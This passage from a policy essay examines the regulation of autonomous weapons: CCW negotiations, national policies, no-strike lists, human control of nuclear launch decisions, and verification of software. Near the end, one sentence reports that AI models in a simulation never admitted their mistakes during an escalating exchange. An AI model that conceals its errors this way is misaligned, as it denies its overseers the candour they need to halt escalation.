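For the same reason, the rule would do little to stop a government determined to destroy power stations as punishment. Russia did not need software to pick Ukraine's power stations as targets. The rule's main benefit would be preventing mistakes and keeping one approval from leading to dozens of strikes that nobody has considered individually.

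*Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft by the group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS), would have limited the targets of these weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC reads as objects that are military by nature. The restriction was gone by July 2026.

### Limits on area, time and human control

The December draft also asked states to make sure that people could anticipate and control a weapon's effects. It asked them to limit the types of target, how long the weapon operates, the area it covers and how many attacks it makes by itself. People would have to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it would have to destroy or disable itself. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

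Such limits would greatly reduce the damage drones could do after circumstances change. A drone that may search two square kilometres for 20 minutes and attack once can't do much, whereas a hundred drones allowed to search a whole province for a week could.

The final agreement differs from the December list. In the last week of talks, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on the manufacture of weapons that armed forces could not use lawfully. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Panama later complained that the adopted text lacked some practical measures for applying human judgment and control. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the text "substantially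 diluted in the last hours", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026).

The adopted text requires control and human judgment, but governments interpret that requirement differently. Italy said people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that nobody has to control a weapon directly at every phase of its use. On Turkey's reading, an officer who sets the limits before launch and then loses contact may have met the requirement.

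In den Bosch also explained how the definition treats an order to attack several things at once. If the planners have picked out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon only a category and it selects which objects to hit, it counts as autonomous. The drone in Zaporizhzhia could be classified either way, because its operator reportedly chose one petrol station but the software was searching for propane tanks in general.

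Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the text fails in this kind of case. Once a drone is flying without a link, people can be liable only for what they did before launch, and they never saw what it would hit. The text also gives no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. The first complaint may be a little too pessimistic, because launching a weapon without adequate checks can itself break the law. But a prosecutor would have to prove what the operator knew, possibly without any record of the attack.

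### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The experts' text went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The conference could have authorised negotiations on a new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it, but on 21 November it failed to do so, Jurist reports. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument" and postponed deciding whether that instrument will be binding.

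*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other countries had added alternatives to all of its main terms. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", both of which Russia reportedly opposed. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

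Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the result agrees with Jurist's account. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, but an opponent could cite it in 2028 to argue that nobody promised one.

In a September session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had said that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted that people must control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how.

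The United States praised the experts' text in the same session and asked for more time to work on how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they carry out their duties. At the November conference, according to Jurist, it preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. This position is more open to detailed discussion than Russia's, but in November it also worked against a binding mandate.

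Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a protocol. They think the laws of war were written for human decisions and need additions. Austria warned in September that another mandate just to discuss the subject would settle nothing, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favour, though Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

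The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted it. Both reactions are understandable. A text that Russia and the United States help to write may influence their armies more than one they ignore, but either country can veto it at the end.

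States could instead write a treaty outside the CCW. Le Poidevin reported in March that In den Bosch saw a risk of this if the talks failed. Supporters have enough votes in the UN General Assembly, which passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions were also written outside the CCW. They reduced the use of both weapons, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise reduce their use without binding some of the armies most likely to use them.

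### What national rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment and realistic tests. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

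Some supervised defences, such as a ship's system for shooting down incoming missiles, don't need this special approval, provided they select only equipment and not people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive has no general list of civilian infrastructure that an autonomous weapon may not select. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress or another country.

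Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Its 2022 policy asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", which may mean watching the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The pledge therefore depends on a narrow meaning of "fully autonomous", and it might still allow a drone that chooses among targets within set limits.

China has called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that definitions with thresholds like "full autonomy" leave out most systems that armies have or will soon have.

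Russia has published less. In Geneva it has accepted human control in principle but has not specified a minimum, so outsiders have no standard for judging its drones over Ukraine.

None of these policies gives power stations, bridges or data centres more protection from autonomous weapons than from other weapons. Governments have sometimes agreed to give particular places extra protection.

### Lists of places not to bomb

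India and Pakistan signed the most durable such agreement on 31 December 1988. Each promised not to attack, or help anyone else attack, the other's nuclear installations, including power reactors, research reactors and enrichment plants. They have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates every 1 January since 1992.

The agreement has outlasted the Kargil war of 1999 and several later crises. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days. Rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, but India denied it and the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation leak.

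The agreement has no inspectors, and each side reportedly suspected that the other's first list was incomplete. It probably holds because it requires little of either side. The list is short, and the two governments may not have been eager to attack the sites on it anyway, since an attack on a reactor would be easy to detect, might spread radiation across the border, and would hardly help the attacker's troops in a brief war. Even so, a list of coordinates can prevent mistakes, and it would be simple to load into an autonomous weapon.

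The energy truces between Russia and Ukraine required much more. The 30-day pause of March 2025 covered power plants, refineries and pipelines, all of which mattered to the war. The two governments dealt separately with Washington and never signed a common text, and nobody was assigned to judge violations. When a Russian gas metering station near Sudzha caught fire on 21 March, each side blamed the other. In late January 2026, during severe cold, Russia agreed at Trump's request to stop striking Kyiv until 1 February. It resumed large attacks on the power system within days of that date.

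Short deadlines may have been part of the problem. As an invented example, suppose a truce saves each side 4 points of damage a month, and a surprise attack on the other's refineries is worth 10 points. A side that expects the truce to last another six months would give up 24 points to gain 10 by attacking, but with only one month left it would give up 4. A short truce can hold if both sides expect to renew it, but Russia and Ukraine had little reason to expect that.

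A similar bargain would be hard to reach for a whole electricity grid. A large country has thousands of substations, and many of them supply factories or bases that the enemy may lawfully attack. An army would have to give up targets it considers valuable, and would suspect its opponent of moving arms production onto the protected grid. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a voluntary norm against cyber operations that unlawfully damage critical infrastructure. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with a cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015.

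A shorter list of protected targets is more likely to succeed. It could include the substations that power cooling systems at nuclear plants, water pumps and large hospitals. Losing these substations could kill many people, and an attacker would give up less military advantage by sparing them than by sparing the whole grid. Two rivals could agree on such a list in peacetime, when neither knows which of them would gain more from an exception.

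Data centres would be harder to protect by agreement. A strike on one is easy to see, but a customer can start running military software there without changing anything outside the building. Governments might still agree not to attack a few sites that hold health records or process payments, if they also kept military computing out of them. Each side would have to trust the other's promise to do so, or rely on spies to check it.

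### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The United States, Britain and France had made similar pledges in 2022. This was the first such statement between Washington and Beijing, but it is one sentence in a meeting summary that doesn't define control or provide a way to check that either country maintains it.

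The pledge also covers only the last decision. AI could still process the warnings, estimate how many missiles are coming and recommend a response. A president who ordered a launch after a false alarm from such software would have kept the pledge. The earlier Western version is broader because it also covers actions "critical to informing" the decision. That wording seems better, because a leader with ten minutes to decide can control the outcome only if the information is sound.

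In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, over American and Russian opposition. Such resolutions are recommendations, so they can't make a nuclear power reveal how its command system works.

Hotlines serve a different purpose, letting one side explain an accident before the other retaliates. Washington and Moscow set up the first in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. In May 2025 Indian and Pakistani military commanders used theirs to arrange a ceasefire. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

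A telephone call could not interrupt a three-minute exchange between machines, but it could stop the next one if the caller admits the mistake, which the models in Payne's simulation never did. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed rules for uncrewed craft based on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. Governments could agree, for instance, on how a drone should signal what it is doing and how closely it may approach a crewed ship. Such rules would suit China and the United States well, because both gain if a collision doesn't escalate.

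### How to inspect software

Arms control inspectors have usually counted physical objects. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, they could check how many warheads a missile carried. They can't check for autonomy in the same way, because a software update can add it to a drone without changing the hardware.

Inspectors could ask to see the code, but an army could install a different version the next day. Few armies would agree to show it, because an enemy could use it to learn how to deceive the weapon. Turkey stated for the record in September that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training data. Limits on hardware don't look promising either, since the computers recovered in Ukraine are ordinary parts for civilian robots.

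In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both physicists, proposed that armies keep proof of human control for each attack:

1. The weapon system records what the operator saw and the order to attack.
2. The army keeps the record secret, but computes a short digital fingerprint from it and gives that to an international body.
3. If another state later questions the attack, the army hands over the record.
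4. Inspectors compute the fingerprint again. If anyone has altered the record, the two won't match.

This would protect secrets and make it hard to change the account afterwards. It would not reveal an attack that the army never recorded, or show that an operator approved an attack without checking it. A drone flying without a communications link could store only the order given before launch, so the method works best where people stay in contact with their weapons.

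Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose deciding which weapons need closer oversight based on what the weapons do. A system would qualify if it depends on machine learning that could fail in unfamiliar conditions and that software helps to decide or advise on the use of lethal force, even under human supervision. This would include decision-support systems, which the CCW definition leaves out. Testers could check how the system performs in a new climate or against unfamiliar vehicles. The approach is promising for a government that wants to control its own army, but a rival would still have to trust that the tested version was the one in use.

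Investigators can also learn from wreckage, as in Zaporizhzhia, but an army that knows they are looking will encrypt its modules.

A rule can be useful even when verification is weak. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet armies have largely complied. However, they had little need for those lasers, whereas both armies in Ukraine badly want drones that jamming can't stop.
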